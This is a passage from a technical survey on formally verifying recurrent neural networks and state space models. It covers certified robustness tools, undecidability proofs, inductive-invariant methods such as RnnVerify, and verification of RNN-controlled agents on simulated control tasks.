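| Simple RNN | 7 | 0.0131 | 0.2424 | 18.5 |
| Simple RNN | 14 | 0.0083 | 0.2891 | 34.8 |
| LSTM | 4 | 0.0202 | 0.2546 | 12.6 |
| LSTM | 7 | 0.0165 | 0.2635 | 16.0 |
| LSTM | 14 | 0.0099 | 0.3148 | 31.8 |

The slicing does not change which images a given ε allows, so the rows are comparable, although each one is a separately trained network. From 4 to 14 steps, the LSTM's certified radius fell by half, while the attack needed a slightly larger change. If the longer networks were easier to fool, the attack distances would probably have fallen too. It is more likely that the bounds became looser, though the attack may also have become less effective at greater lengths.

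On a server with 16 graphics processors, certifying 1,000 images took about 4 hours for LSTMs with 4 slices and a day for LSTMs with 14 slices.

### Better planes

Ryou and colleagues sped up the search for planes in their tool PROVER. It evaluates the product at 100 random points of the rectangle and uses a linear program to find the plane that lies below all the sampled values while leaving as little space as possible. This plane may still rise above the surface between the sampled points, so PROVER calculates the largest overshoot, which can only occur at an edge, at a corner or where the gap between the plane and the surface has zero slope. Lowering the plane by that amount gives a sound bound.

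The plane that fits best at one unit is not always the one that helps most with the final proof. A second version of PROVER therefore computes five candidate planes per bound and uses gradient descent to find the mix that brings the whole proof closest to success. On three-layer LSTMs that read each MNIST image in 4 slices, the mixed planes certified 95% of the test images at ε = 0.01, compared with 65% for the single best-fitting planes.

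The number of steps affected the share of images certified more than any other dimension of the network. With 32 units in one layer, the mixed planes certified 91% of images at 4 slices and 63% at 7, while the time rose from 14.5 to 32.1 seconds. Raising the number of units from 32 to 128 at 4 slices increased the time to 52.4 seconds, but the certified share rose slightly, to 95%.

PROVER and POPQORN were also compared directly on an LSTM with 7 slices, where only one slice at a time could change. PROVER certified larger changes at every position. In the slowest case, when the first slice varied, it took 65 seconds per image with single planes and 348 with mixed ones, compared with 2,160 for POPQORN. All the methods gave smaller radii for early slices than for late ones. Ryou and colleagues attribute this to approximation error, which passes through six more steps when it starts in the first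 slice. Ko and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in digits recorded as pen strokes and attributed it to the task, since an early point influences everything drawn after it. Both effects probably contribute, but a certified radius alone can't show how much is due to each.

PROVER was also the first verifier to certify speech classifiers. One LSTM recognized spoken digits with 83.6% accuracy from recordings averaging about 15 frames. Using single planes, PROVER certified 86% of the correctly classified recordings against noise at −90 decibels relative to the loudest sample, and 70% at −80. For a harder network that recognized 35 words, it certified 75% at −110 decibels and 46% at −100, using mixed planes. A change at −100 decibels is one hundred-thousandth of the loudest sample. An attacker editing a 16-bit sound file could not make a change that small, because the smallest change the file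 can store is about one thirty-thousandth of full volume.

### Cert-RNN and longer inputs

Cert-RNN, a tool by Du and colleagues, represents each set of states as a zonotope, in which every number in the state is a centre value plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. The rotation example used the same form when it wrote every state in terms of a and b. This form represents linear steps exactly. For gate products, an earlier version bounded the sigmoid, the tanh and their multiplication separately, which introduced three errors. The final version bounds the whole product at once without having to search for planes, using formulas for nine cases that depend on the signs and ranges of the two inputs.

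The tests on MNIST again let one slice change at a time, and the reported radius is that of the most sensitive slice. For LSTMs with 32 units:

| Steps | Radius, Cert-RNN | Radius, POPQORN | Minutes, Cert-RNN | Minutes, POPQORN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0187 | 0.0152 | 2.66 | 46.78 |
| 2 | 0.0176 | 0.0147 | 8.42 | 150.00 |
| 4 | 0.0095 | 0.0093 | 29.24 | 551.70 |
| 7 | 0.0056 | 0.0054 | 90.99 | 1,522.77 |

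Cert-RNN was about 17 to 19 times faster, depending on the length. Its advantage in precision fell from 23% at one step to 4% at seven, so tighter bounds on each product did not stop the certified radii from shrinking with length. Du and colleagues conclude from the shrinking radii that LSTMs with fewer steps are more robust. That does not follow, because a certified radius is only a lower limit on the real one. The attack results from 2019 also suggest the opposite.

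The results for simple recurrent networks vary less regularly with length. With 32 units, the radius was 0.0157 at 2 steps, 0.0222 at 4, 0.0037 at 7 and 0.0270 at 14. Each figure comes from a different trained network, and the differences between the networks' weights evidently outweighed the effect of length. Simple networks have no gate products, so a verifier introduces less error at each step.

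Certifying LSTMs became very slow on text. For movie reviews of about 22 words, Cert-RNN took 40 minutes on a simple network and 41 hours on an LSTM. For web addresses of about 48 characters, the LSTM took almost seven days. POPQORN needed more than a day for a single word, so Du and colleagues report no LSTM results for it on these tasks. The certificates also cover only small shifts in the vector of numbers that represents one word or character, so they do not cover replacing that word with another.

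Training can make a network easier to certify. Du and colleagues retrained the simple network for web addresses with a penalty on the worst case their bounds allowed. The average certified radius rose from 0.0361 to 0.0730, but accuracy fell from 94% to 91%.

### Work since 2025

More recent work on fixed lengths refines the same approach. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (2025) returns to the product σ(x)·tanh(y) and chooses the two bounding planes so that the solid between them has a small volume and surface area. Lin and Hong split ranges that cross zero, which makes the linear bounds exact for ReLU and much tighter for tanh and sigmoid. Splitting every such range would again produce exponentially many cases, so they estimate how much each hidden state contributes to the property and split only at the most important time steps. On pen-stroke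 digits and small colour photographs, they certified more inputs than methods without splitting, but needed extra time, which differed between ReLU and tanh networks.

For a given input, a state space model's update is linear in the old state. In Mamba, however, the factor that multiplies the old state depends on the input. A robustness proof covers a whole range of inputs, so the verifier must handle a product of two varying numbers, as in an LSTM.

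If that factor is a fixed matrix A, interval bounds can work well. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) gives a simple condition, which is that the absolute values in each row of A add up to less than 1. Each step then shrinks the intervals before the new input widens them, and they settle at a constant width. The toy variant that halves its state meets this condition because its factor is 1/2. For the 45-degree rotation, each row's sum is √2, the rate at which its intervals grew. Shrinking the state by 20% as well as rotating it would lower the sums only to 1.13, so the intervals would still grow even as the real states shrank toward zero. This matters for Mamba-3, which rotates pairs of coordinates, but the formal result covers only a small model with a fixed matrix, not Mamba itself.

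*A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models* (2026) allows the factor to depend on the input. It bounds how far the states of two runs can drift apart when both start from the same state. The theorem treats one coordinate at a time and requires the factor to be a real number between 0 and 1, so it excludes Mamba-3. Each certificate also applies to only one block of the network. The paper does not combine the certificates into a guarantee about a complete model's output, which depends on all the blocks together.

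### Recurrent networks in the verification competition

General verifiers compete each year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that eight teams ran their tools on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. The competition uses the ONNX file format for networks and VNN-LIB for properties, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the same arrangement for the following year. Neither report's abstract mentions a category for recurrent networks.

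An ONNX file can contain an LSTM layer, but a VNN-LIB property usually constrains a fixed list of input and output numbers, so it describes sequences of one length. A recurrent network can therefore be unrolled into a feed-forward network and given to a verifier, but if the network is an LSTM, the verifier must still be able to bound products of gates.

The specialized tools have no common test of this kind. The POPQORN, PROVER and Cert-RNN teams each trained their own networks and used their own hardware, and their timings of the same method differ widely. For POPQORN on a 7-step LSTM with 32 units, Ryou and colleagues measured 36 minutes per image when only the first slice varied, while Du and colleagues measured about 25 hours when each slice varied in turn.

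## Can a property be decided for inputs of every length?

Every method described so far requires the sequence length to be set in advance. A more general algorithm would decide, in finite time, whether any given property of any given recurrent network holds for inputs of every length. No such algorithm can exist if the network computes with exact numbers. One does exist for networks on real hardware, where every number has a fixed number of bits, but it could need more steps than any computer will ever perform.

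### What it means for a question to be undecidable

A yes-or-no question about networks is decidable if one algorithm always stops with the correct answer for every network. Verifying a feed-forward ReLU network is NP-complete but decidable, because trying every combination of active and inactive units, though slow, eventually ends. Bollig contrasts this with the emptiness problem for recurrent networks, where the task of determining whether a network accepts any sequence is undecidable.

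Undecidability means that no procedure can settle the question for every network in the class. In the standard example, the halting problem, no program can predict, for every other program, whether it will stop or run forever. Individual cases can still be easy. A two-line proof shows that the toy network that halves its old state stays below 6 for inputs of every length.

Unrolling a recurrent ReLU network to one length after another, and running a complete verifier at each, will still eventually find any violation that exists. If there is none, the search never ends. Because the problem is undecidable, no method can prove the property in every case where it holds.

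### A Turing machine inside a network

Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, showed that recurrent networks can simulate any Turing machine, and so can compute anything that an ordinary program can. A Turing machine has a finite set of control states and an unlimited tape, which it reads and rewrites one cell at a time. Their network is a simple RNN with rational weights and an activation function that clips each value to the range from 0 to 1. It stores its state exactly, however many digits that takes.

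The tape can grow without limit but the number of units is fixed, so Siegelmann and Sontag store the tape in the digits of the state. They cut it at the machine's current position and treat each half as a stack, with the symbol nearest the cut on top. A stack of 0s and 1s becomes a base-4 fraction q, with the digit 1 for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1. Adding, removing and reading a symbol s are then simple arithmetic:

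add s: new q = q/4 + (2s + 1)/4

remove s: new q = 4q − (2s + 1)

top symbol = clip(4q − 2)

For example, a stack with 1 on top and 0 below it is encoded as 3/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125. Its top symbol is clip(4 · 0.8125 − 2) = clip(1.25) = 1. Removing that symbol gives 4 · 0.8125 − 3 = 0.25, which encodes a single 0. The top symbol is now clip(4 · 0.25 − 2) = clip(−1) = 0, which is correct.

*Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) explains why ordinary binary digits would not work. In binary, 0.0111… and 0.1 are the same number, so two different tapes would share a code. Reading the first digit would also require a sudden jump, but a clipped unit is continuous. With the digits 1 and 3, q is below 1/2 when the top symbol is 0 and at least 3/4 when it is 1, so the unit can rise continuously from 0 to 1 between those values.

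The network takes about four steps to simulate each step of the machine, and 1,058 units are enough to simulate a universal machine, which can run any program. An algorithm that could tell whether a given unit ever takes the value 0 would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists. The result also holds for ReLU networks, because clip(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).

The proof assumes unlimited precision and unlimited computing time between inputs, both of which *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) describes as unrealistic. Each symbol takes up two binary digits of q, so a 32-bit fraction can hold only 16 symbols. Networks also normally take only one step per input element. Without these assumptions, networks of simple on-off units can recognize only regular languages, the patterns that a machine with finitely many states can check. Siegelmann and Sontag noted that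 their question becomes decidable for on-off units, because such a network has only finitely many states.

Bournez and colleagues prove that the problem is undecidable even for a ReLU network of width 4 that repeatedly updates a state of four numbers without further input. Verifiers usually check a whole box of starting states, almost none of which encode a tape. An invalid state might therefore reach the forbidden region without corresponding to any real computation. The fourth number guards against this. It starts at zero, becomes positive as soon as the network reads an invalid digit, and never returns to zero.

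The smooth gates of LSTMs and GRUs raise a further difficulty. Bournez and colleagues note that for tanh and similar functions, whether exact verification is decidable depends on contested mathematical hypotheses, even for a single pass through a feed-forward network. They avoid the problem by allowing a small tolerance in the output, which makes the single-pass question NP-complete.

### A state space model that checks a computation

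*The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (Alsmann and Lange, 2025) shows that these results apply even to practical networks, which take only one step per input element. Here the input is a word, a finite sequence of symbols from a fixed alphabet. The model accepts a word if its output after the last symbol is 1, and the satisfiability problem is to decide whether the model accepts any word. Many safety properties reduce to this problem. For example, a filter that should reject every message with a forbidden symbol fails exactly when it accepts some message that contains one.

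The proof uses Minsky machines, which have a finite set of states and two counters. In each step, the machine adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1 from it or tests whether it is zero. Whether such a machine ever reaches its final state is undecidable. The state space model checks a record of a run instead of running the machine itself. Each symbol in the record names an action and the machine state that follows.

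The model has three layers. The first updates the counters by adding 1, −1 or 0 at each step. The second recovers the previous machine state and checks that the rules and the counters allow the action. It outputs 0 for a valid step and 1 for an invalid one. The third adds up the errors. The model accepts if the total is 0 and the record ends in the machine's final state.

Suppose a machine has states A, B and F. From A, it adds 1 to its first counter and moves to B. In B, it subtracts 1 and stays in B if the counter is positive, or moves to the final state F if the counter is zero. The record "add, now in B; subtract, now in B; zero test, now in F" gives the counter values 1, 0 and 0. The model accepts this record because it contains no error and ends in F. The shorter record "add, now in B; zero test, now in F" contains an error because the counter is 1 at the zero test. For a machine with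 n states, each layer works with 2n + 9 numbers, or 15 in this example.

Recovering the previous machine state takes a small trick. For each bit xₜ of the state's code, the layer computes

hₜ = hₜ₋₁/4 + xₜ

The current bit contributes 0 or 1 to hₜ and the previous bit 0 or 1/4, while all earlier bits together contribute at most 1/12. A feed-forward network can therefore compute the previous bit from hₜ, whatever the earlier bits were.

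The model accepts some word exactly when the Minsky machine reaches its final state, so an algorithm for satisfiability would also decide whether the machine reaches that state, which is undecidable. The model needs no extra computing time between inputs, because the word can be long enough to provide every step of the run. It also needs much less precision than it would to simulate a tape. After n steps the counters are at most n, so 20 bits are enough for a million steps and 40 for a trillion. Satisfiability is therefore undecidable even if the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the input length.

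Limiting the length of the word makes the problem decidable. Its complexity class then depends on how the limit is written, because complexity theory measures effort against the size of the problem's description, and a limit of 1,000 takes a thousand strokes in unary but only ten digits in binary. With a unary limit, the problem is NP-complete. Running the model on a proposed word is quick, but finding a word it accepts can be hard even if the model only adds. For example, one can ask which of the numbers 3, 5 and 9 add up to 12. The word lists the positions of the chosen numbers, and the state adds up those numbers and counts how often each one appears. The model accepts "1, 3" because 3 + 9 = 12. With a binary limit, the word may be exponentially longer than the description, and the problem is at least as hard as any in PSPACE for models like Mamba, whose factor on the old state depends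 on the input.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the problem, though possibly only in a great deal of time. The hardest of these, called PSPACE-complete, are probably harder than NP-complete problems. Alsmann and Lange show that satisfiability for these input-gated models is PSPACE-complete if the number of bits is constant and at least six, even with no limit on length. Their hardness proof encodes statements about sequences such as "p holds until q does". The model reads the sequence backwards and tracks whether p has held without a break since it read q. At each step it multiplies the stored value by the current value of p and adds the current value of q, capping the result at 1. The multiplication requires a factor that depends on the input, and it is not known whether the problem is easier for models with a constant factor.

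### What a fixed number of bits changes

With a fixed number of bits, the state can take only finitely many values, so a long enough run must repeat a state. Suppose the toy network takes whole-number inputs from −3 to 3 and stores its state in three bits, so that any result above 7 becomes 7. The inputs 3, −3, 3, −3, 3, 3, 3 produce the states 3, 0, 3, 0, 3, 6, 7. After four steps the state is 0, as it was at the start, so the last three inputs alone also lead to 7. Whenever a run visits the same state twice before its last input, we can remove the inputs between the two visits without changing the final output. There are eight possible states, so the shortest input sequence that produces a given output has at most eight elements.

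A state space model with L layers, d numbers per layer and b bits per number has at most 2^(Ldb) states. By the same argument, if it accepts any word, it accepts one no longer than 2^(Ldb). Alsmann and Lange's lemma has an extra factor of 2 in the exponent, but the conclusion is the same. The argument does not depend on the update being linear, so it also applies to an LSTM or GRU in fixed-precision arithmetic.

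If no sequence of up to 2^(Ldb) elements violates the property, then no sequence of any length does, so unrolling the network that far gives a complete proof. An algorithm can search for a violation with little memory by guessing the sequence one symbol at a time and storing only the current state and a step counter, so the problem is in PSPACE.

If a network's whole state is 128 numbers of 32 bits each, it takes up 4,096 bits and has at most 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ values, or about 10¹²³³. A computer that had checked a billion states per second since the beginning of the universe would have covered about 4 × 10²⁶ of them, and no computer could store an unrolled network with one copy per possible state. Even the pendulum agent's network from the first unrolling experiments, which has 16 hidden units, would have up to 2⁵¹² states at 32 bits per unit. Enumeration is realistic only for tiny states, such as two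 16-bit numbers, which have about 4.3 billion combinations.

The bound describes the worst case, and many networks need far fewer steps. The three-bit toy network can reach all eight states within three steps, so checking longer sequences reveals no new outputs. But the bound cannot be much lower in general. A network that works as a 4,096-bit counter, adding 1 at each step, passes through every state before repeating one.

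The finite-state argument applies to a network run with rounded arithmetic, whereas most proofs describe one that computes exactly. In exact arithmetic, inputs of 3 raise the original toy network's state without limit. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the numbers just above 2²⁶ = 67,108,864 lie 8 apart, so adding 3 to 2²⁶ rounds back to 2²⁶, and the state stops growing there after about 18 million steps. The property "the output never exceeds 70 million" is therefore false for the exact network but true for the program that runs it. A verifier that relies on the finite number of states has to model this rounding, whereas the mixed-integer programs used for unrolled networks treat all values as exact.

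### Is the hidden state the cause?

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) proves that satisfiability is also undecidable for transformer encoders, again even if precision grows only logarithmically with length. Recurrence is therefore not the only source of difficulty, since transformer encoders have no hidden state that passes from step to step. They process the whole sequence at once, and each position collects information from the others through attention.

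The proof uses a puzzle in which tiles must fill a triangle, which can be any size, so that all neighbours match and the first and last tiles are the given ones. Whether such a puzzle has a solution is undecidable. The input word lists the tiles row by row. Attention gives each position access to the next tile in its row and the tile in the same column of the next row, and a feed-forward network checks that they match. The encoder accepts exactly the words that describe a solved puzzle.

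In both proofs, the input is a proposed solution of unlimited size, and the network only has to check it. The state space model gets the information for this check from its hidden state, and the encoder gets it through attention. Limiting the input length also has similar effects for both models. The table also includes the width-4 networks of Bournez and colleagues, where the limit is on the number of repetitions. NEXPTIME is the counterpart of NP for solutions that take exponential time to check, and it includes all of PSPACE.

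| Network | Limit in unary | Limit in binary | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-gated state space model | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME | Undecidable |
| Transformer encoder | NP-complete | NEXPTIME-complete | Undecidable |
| Repeated width-4 ReLU network | NP-complete | NEXPTIME-complete | Undecidable |

The transformer results depend on details of the model. Sälzer and colleagues assume that attention selects only the highest-scoring positions, whereas practical transformers use softmax, which gives every position some weight. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) cites a later proof that verification is also undecidable with softmax if precision is finite but unbounded. At fixed precision, a hidden state may make the problem easier, because a recurrent model can discard each element after reading it, which keeps satisfiability within PSPACE. For fixed-precision transformer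 encoders, satisfiability is decidable but NEXPTIME-hard if arbitrary positional encodings are allowed.

A feed-forward network also becomes part of a loop when it controls an environment that supplies its next input. In *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments*, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2021) study an agent without memory, whose ReLU network chooses each action using only the current state of the environment. They prove that it is undecidable whether such a system eventually reaches a given condition. This result, first published in a 2020 conference paper of the same title, holds even if the environment is deterministic and follows a simple piecewise-linear rule.

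Their proof again stores a Turing machine's tape in the digits of a number, this time in the environment's state. The agent's network outputs a constant, and the environment does all the computing. In a second construction, the environment only copies the agent's action into its next state, and the feed-forward network computes each step of the machine. Both constructions require the numbers to keep their full precision around the loop between agent and environment. Replacing a recurrent controller with a memoryless one therefore does not make such questions decidable in general. Limiting the number of steps does make them decidable, but the problem is still PSPACE-hard for the properties that Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues consider, which can refer to several possible futures of the environment.

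## How can a recurrent network be verified without unrolling it?

A recurrent network applies the same update at every time step, so a proof about one step can cover a run of any length. Such a proof needs an inductive invariant, which is a statement about the hidden state that every step preserves. Because the general problem is undecidable, no method finds a proof in every case that needs one. Practical tools search for invariants of a simple form and fail if that form is not enough. Other methods avoid building an unrolled network but still follow the run step by step, so their proofs hold only up to a chosen length.

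### Proof by inductive invariant

An inductive invariant is a condition that holds in the starting state and, whenever it holds in one state, also holds in every state that an allowed step can produce from that state. It therefore holds in every reachable state. If every state that satisfies the invariant also satisfies the property being verified, the property holds for inputs of every length.

The earlier proof about the toy network that halves its old state was of this kind. This leaky network has the update

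new state = max(0, 0.5 · old state + input)

with inputs between −3 and 3. The invariant is "the state is at most 6". The starting state 0 satisfies it, and a feed-forward verifier can check the step with one query about one copy of the network. It treats the old state as an ordinary input between 0 and 6 and looks for a case in which the new state exceeds 6. There is none, so the output, which equals the state, stays below 16 at every length.

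A statement can be true of every reachable state and still fail the second condition. In the earlier example, where each step rotates a pair of numbers (x, y) by 45 degrees, neither number ever exceeds √2 in size. But this statement also allows the unreachable point (√2, √2), which the next step takes beyond the limit.

We can solve the problem by strengthening the statement to add that neither x + y nor x − y exceeds 2 in size. The new coordinates are the old difference and the old sum divided by √2, so they are at most 2/√2 = √2 in size. The new sum and difference are, in size, √2 times an old coordinate, so they are at most √2 × √2 = 2. Each bound after a step follows from the other bound before it, so together they prove the limit of √2 for runs of any length.

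These inequalities describe an octagon, and separate ranges for x and y cannot express that shape. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis*, by Zhang, Shinn and colleagues, studies networks that neuroscientists use as models of decision-making. According to Jacoby and colleagues, the paper's method computes invariants that are polytopes, regions with flat sides like this octagon. Polytopes can express relations between units, but they are harder to find and compute with than separate ranges.

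### Replacing the memory with a bounded input

Jacoby and colleagues use simpler invariants and an existing feed-forward verifier for the proofs. They remove the network's loop by replacing each memory unit with an input that has the same weights, and they add one input for the current time step, t. The resulting network, which they call the snapshot network, therefore has only one more neuron than the original. It computes a single step at any time t, and the invariant limits which memory values the verifier may combine with that t.

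For the original toy network, with inputs between −3 and 3, the invariant is

memory at step t ≤ 3(t − 1)

where the memory at step t is the state that step t − 1 left behind. The verifier has to settle two queries.

1. Is the invariant inductive? At t = 1 the memory is 0, as required. The verifier then looks for a memory of at most 3(t − 1) and an allowed input that produce a new state above 3t. The largest possible new state is 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, so there is none.
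2. Does the invariant imply the property? For t between 1 and 5, the memory is at most 12 and the output at most 15, so the output can't reach 16 within five steps.

The verifier treats time t as a real number, so it also considers times such as 2.5. These extra cases can stop it from proving a true property, but they can't cause it to prove a false one.

The tool finds the slope 3 by itself. It assumes that the memory lies between two straight lines of the form α(t − 1), where the lower and upper limits each have their own slope α. For a single memory unit, it finds each slope by binary search. Suppose the search for the upper limit starts between 0 and 8. Slope 4 passes the first query but fails the second, because it allows an output of 4 · 4 + 3 = 19 at step 5, so the tool tries 2. Slope 2 fails the first query because 2(t − 1) + 3 is more than 2t, so the tool tries 3, which passes both.

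This invariant holds at every step of a run of any length, but its bound rises with t, so it can't prove a fixed limit for all lengths. The original toy network has no such limit. The leaky network has one, but these straight-line bounds can't prove it. Every line starts at 0 when t = 1, and its slope must be at least 3 because the memory can already be 3 at step 2. With slope 3, the bound on the output is 0.5 · 3(t − 1) + 3, which is 15 at step 9 and 16.5 at step 10. The method therefore proves that the output stays below 16 for runs of up to nine steps but not ten, although the constant bound of 6 proves it for every length.

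For networks with several recurrent layers, the tool handles the layers in order, using the invariants of earlier layers to prove those of later ones. Jacoby and colleagues illustrate this with a second unit that adds up the outputs of the toy unit, and propose the bound 9(t − 1) for its memory. Over five steps this bound is true but not inductive. At step 4 it allows a memory of 27, and the first unit can add 12, which gives 39 and exceeds the bound of 36 at step 5. The smallest slope that passes the inductive check for the first four steps is 12. With that slope, the output bound at step 5 is 48 + 15 = 63, which is too high to prove the example's property that the output stays below 60. The real maximum is 3 + 6 + 9 + 12 + 15 = 45.

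Units in the same layer are harder still, because each memory value can affect all of them. In another of the paper's examples, two units start with upper slopes of 8 and 0. The second unit needs a slope of at least 3, but raising it to 3 breaks the bound on the first. The first unit's new value at step 3 can then reach 3 + 16 + 6 = 25, above the permitted 24. The tool therefore uses a mixed-integer linear program to choose all of a layer's slopes together and make them as tight as it can. This program covers every time step up to the limit but only one layer at a time, and it was never the bottleneck in the experiments.

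### The speaker recognition experiments

Jacoby and colleagues built the method into a tool called RnnVerify. They first compared it with RNSVerify, the unrolling tool of Akintunde and colleagues, on a small network with one hidden layer. Both tools proved every query. For a run of 180 steps, RnnVerify took 2.5 seconds, while RNSVerify had not finished after 24 hours.

The main experiment used six networks of about 220 neurons, trained to tell 20 speakers apart. Most of these neurons had no memory, because each network had only one or two recurrent layers of 2 to 8 memory units, followed by five ordinary layers of 32 neurons. The 25 test inputs were simpler than real recordings, because each was a single vector of 40 numbers repeated at every step. An attacker could change each number by up to 0.01, and by a different amount at each step. The tool tried to prove only that the second-ranked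 speaker could not overtake the first, so a proof does not rule out that one of the other 18 speakers could.

| Memory units per recurrent layer | Proven at 2 steps | At 5 steps | At 10 steps | At 20 steps | All lengths from 2 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 of 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 475 of 475 |
| 2 and 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 475 |
| 4 | 25 | 25 | 14 | 12 | 336 |
| 4 and 2 | 25 | 19 | 16 | 15 | 329 |
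| 4 and 4 | 25 | 25 | 8 | 8 | 240 |
| 8 | 25 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 64 |

RnnVerify proved 1,919 of the 2,850 queries, or 67%. The median time was 5.39 seconds and the longest was 5,701 seconds, and the tool spent 85% of its time checking invariants. Half of the proofs came from the two networks with only two memory units per layer. With eight units, the method already failed for 20 of the 25 inputs at three steps. The method therefore handles long runs well when the network has very few memory units, but eight were usually too many for bounds of this form.

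The remaining 931 queries are undecided. A proof can fail even when the network has no fault, because the verifier may have picked a memory value that no input sequence produces. For the leaky network at step 10, for example, it could report a memory of 27 and an input of 3, which give an output of 16.5, although the real memory never exceeds 6. A tester cannot simply replay such a result, because it consists of a state and one input instead of a whole sequence. After a failed proof, RnnVerify tightens the slopes and tries again, up to a preset number of times. Jacoby and colleagues attribute the failures on longer runs to the straight lines, which keep rising with t while the neurons' values usually do not.

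### Agents that may run forever

Proofs that cover every input length matter most for controllers, which may run with no fixed end. In *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023) presented the first sound algorithm for proving that a condition always holds when a recurrent network controls an agent. The environment may be non-deterministic, meaning the same action can have several outcomes.

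The algorithm collects every action that the agent could take after any history in which C has held. It then checks whether any of these actions can move the environment from a state in C to one outside it. If not, and if the run starts in C, C holds forever, because C is itself an inductive invariant. "Below 16" would pass such a test in the leaky network, since any state below 16 leads to one below 11. If the check fails, it doesn't settle whether C always holds, because C may be true without being inductive. The paper is an extended abstract and reports no experiments.

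For runs of limited length, Hosseini and Lomuscio replace the unrolled networks with a recursive mixed-integer program that describes the possible states of each recurrent layer at step t in terms of those at step t − 1. The program uses fewer variables than unrolling and is equally exact, but it still grows with every step.

Hosseini and colleagues extended this work in 2025 to several agents and to all properties in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "at the next step", "always", "eventually" and "until". They prove that properties about a limited number of steps are decidable if the agents and the environment follow piecewise-linear rules. Properties about endless runs are undecidable in general. Their definitions also allow LSTMs and state space models such as Mamba, but all the recurrent agents in their experiments are simple RNNs. Mamba's input-dependent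 update is not piecewise-linear, so the exact method would apply only to an approximation of it.

Their tool first tries a fast method called bound propagation through time. It applies interval or similar bounds to the environment's state and the agents' hidden states together, one step at a time. One of their examples has two inputs between 0 and 1 and the update

new z = ReLU(ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + old z)

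The first inner unit lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 2. Bound propagation combines the largest value of the first with the smallest value of the second, so its upper limit for z rises by 1 per step. It can therefore prove that z is at most 2 after two steps, but it can't prove this after three. But those two values can't occur together, because x₁ is never negative and so the second unit is always at least as large as the first. As a result, z is 0 at every step.

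(The printed algorithm has a gap in its final check. It compares only the lowest and highest corners of the ranges with the property, and this is not enough if the property subtracts one number from another. When x and y both range from 0 to 1, x − y is 0 at both corners but 1 at the point (1, 0).)

If the bounds do not settle the question, the tool uses them to shrink the exact mixed-integer program and then solves it. In the example, x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so the second inner unit is always active and the program needs no 0-or-1 variable for it.

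### Closing the unbounded cases

Checking runs of limited length can refute an "always" property or prove an "eventually" property. To prove an "always" property or refute an "eventually" property, Hosseini and colleagues use lassos and invariants.

A lasso is a run that returns to an earlier state without having reached the goal. It can repeat the loop forever, so "the run eventually reaches the goal" is false. Both the environment and the hidden state must return to their earlier values, or the agent might act differently the second time.

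The argument requires one run that visits the same state twice. The algorithm as printed checks only whether the sets of states possible at two different times overlap, which is a weaker condition. Suppose an object starts at position 0 or 1 and moves one unit to the right at each step. Position 1 is possible both at the start and after one step, but no run visits it twice, and every run eventually reaches position 10. The printed algorithm would report that "eventually reaches 10" is false. A correct version must check that both visits occur in the same run.

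To prove an "always" property, the tool searches for an invariant in two ways. The minimal search starts with the initial states and keeps adding the states that the next step can produce, until a step adds nothing new. The maximal search starts with every state in the permitted range and applies the update repeatedly, until all the states that remain satisfy the property. This covers the run only after that many updates, so the tool also checks the real run at each earlier step.

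The leaky network shows why both searches are useful. From state 0, the largest possible state is 3 after one step, then 4.5, then 5.25. It approaches 6 without reaching it, so every step adds new states and the minimal search never ends. If the maximal search starts with all states between 0 and 100, the largest state falls to 53, 29.5, 17.75 and then 11.9. After four steps every state is below 16, which completes the proof. But this search needs a finite starting range, since half of an unlimited range is still unlimited.

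An invariant can also refute "eventually", by showing that the run never reaches the goal.

### Results on simulated control tasks

Hosseini and colleagues tested "always" properties on a cart that has to balance a pole. The pole starts upright with the cart in the centre. Each property requires the cart to stay within 1 unit of the centre and the pole to stay within a maximum lean, which ranges from π/40 (4.5 degrees) to π/10 (18 degrees). For an agent with two recurrent layers of 16 units, the tool proved every property for runs of unlimited length in about 12 seconds or less. An agent with one layer of 16 units violated all of them, which the tool showed in under 3 seconds.

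A single layer of 32 units was much harder. The tool found an invariant for π/40 in 41 seconds, but timed out after 10,000 seconds for π/30 and π/10. The proof for π/40 already covers these looser limits, so a user could skip those queries, but the times show how unpredictable the search is. All these guarantees apply to a piecewise-linear approximation of the cart's physics.

For a pendulum that should eventually swing upright, bound propagation alone did not settle any case. Verification of the agent with two recurrent layers timed out for three of the four target heights. If the program uses the lasso test as printed, any negative verdicts on this task also need checking.

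The comparison with earlier tools used a simulated moon lander, controlled by two recurrent layers of 32 units, and a property about its tilt after exactly t steps. For a limit of π/30, the times in seconds were:

| Steps t | RNSVerify (unrolling) | Recursive program alone | With bounds and simplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 5.8 | under 0.1 |
| 3 | 413.8 | 25.6 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 8,648.9 | 77.7 | 50.4 |
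| 8 | over 10,000 | 335.9 | 193.4 |
| 10 | over 10,000 | 1,392.0 | 396.2 |

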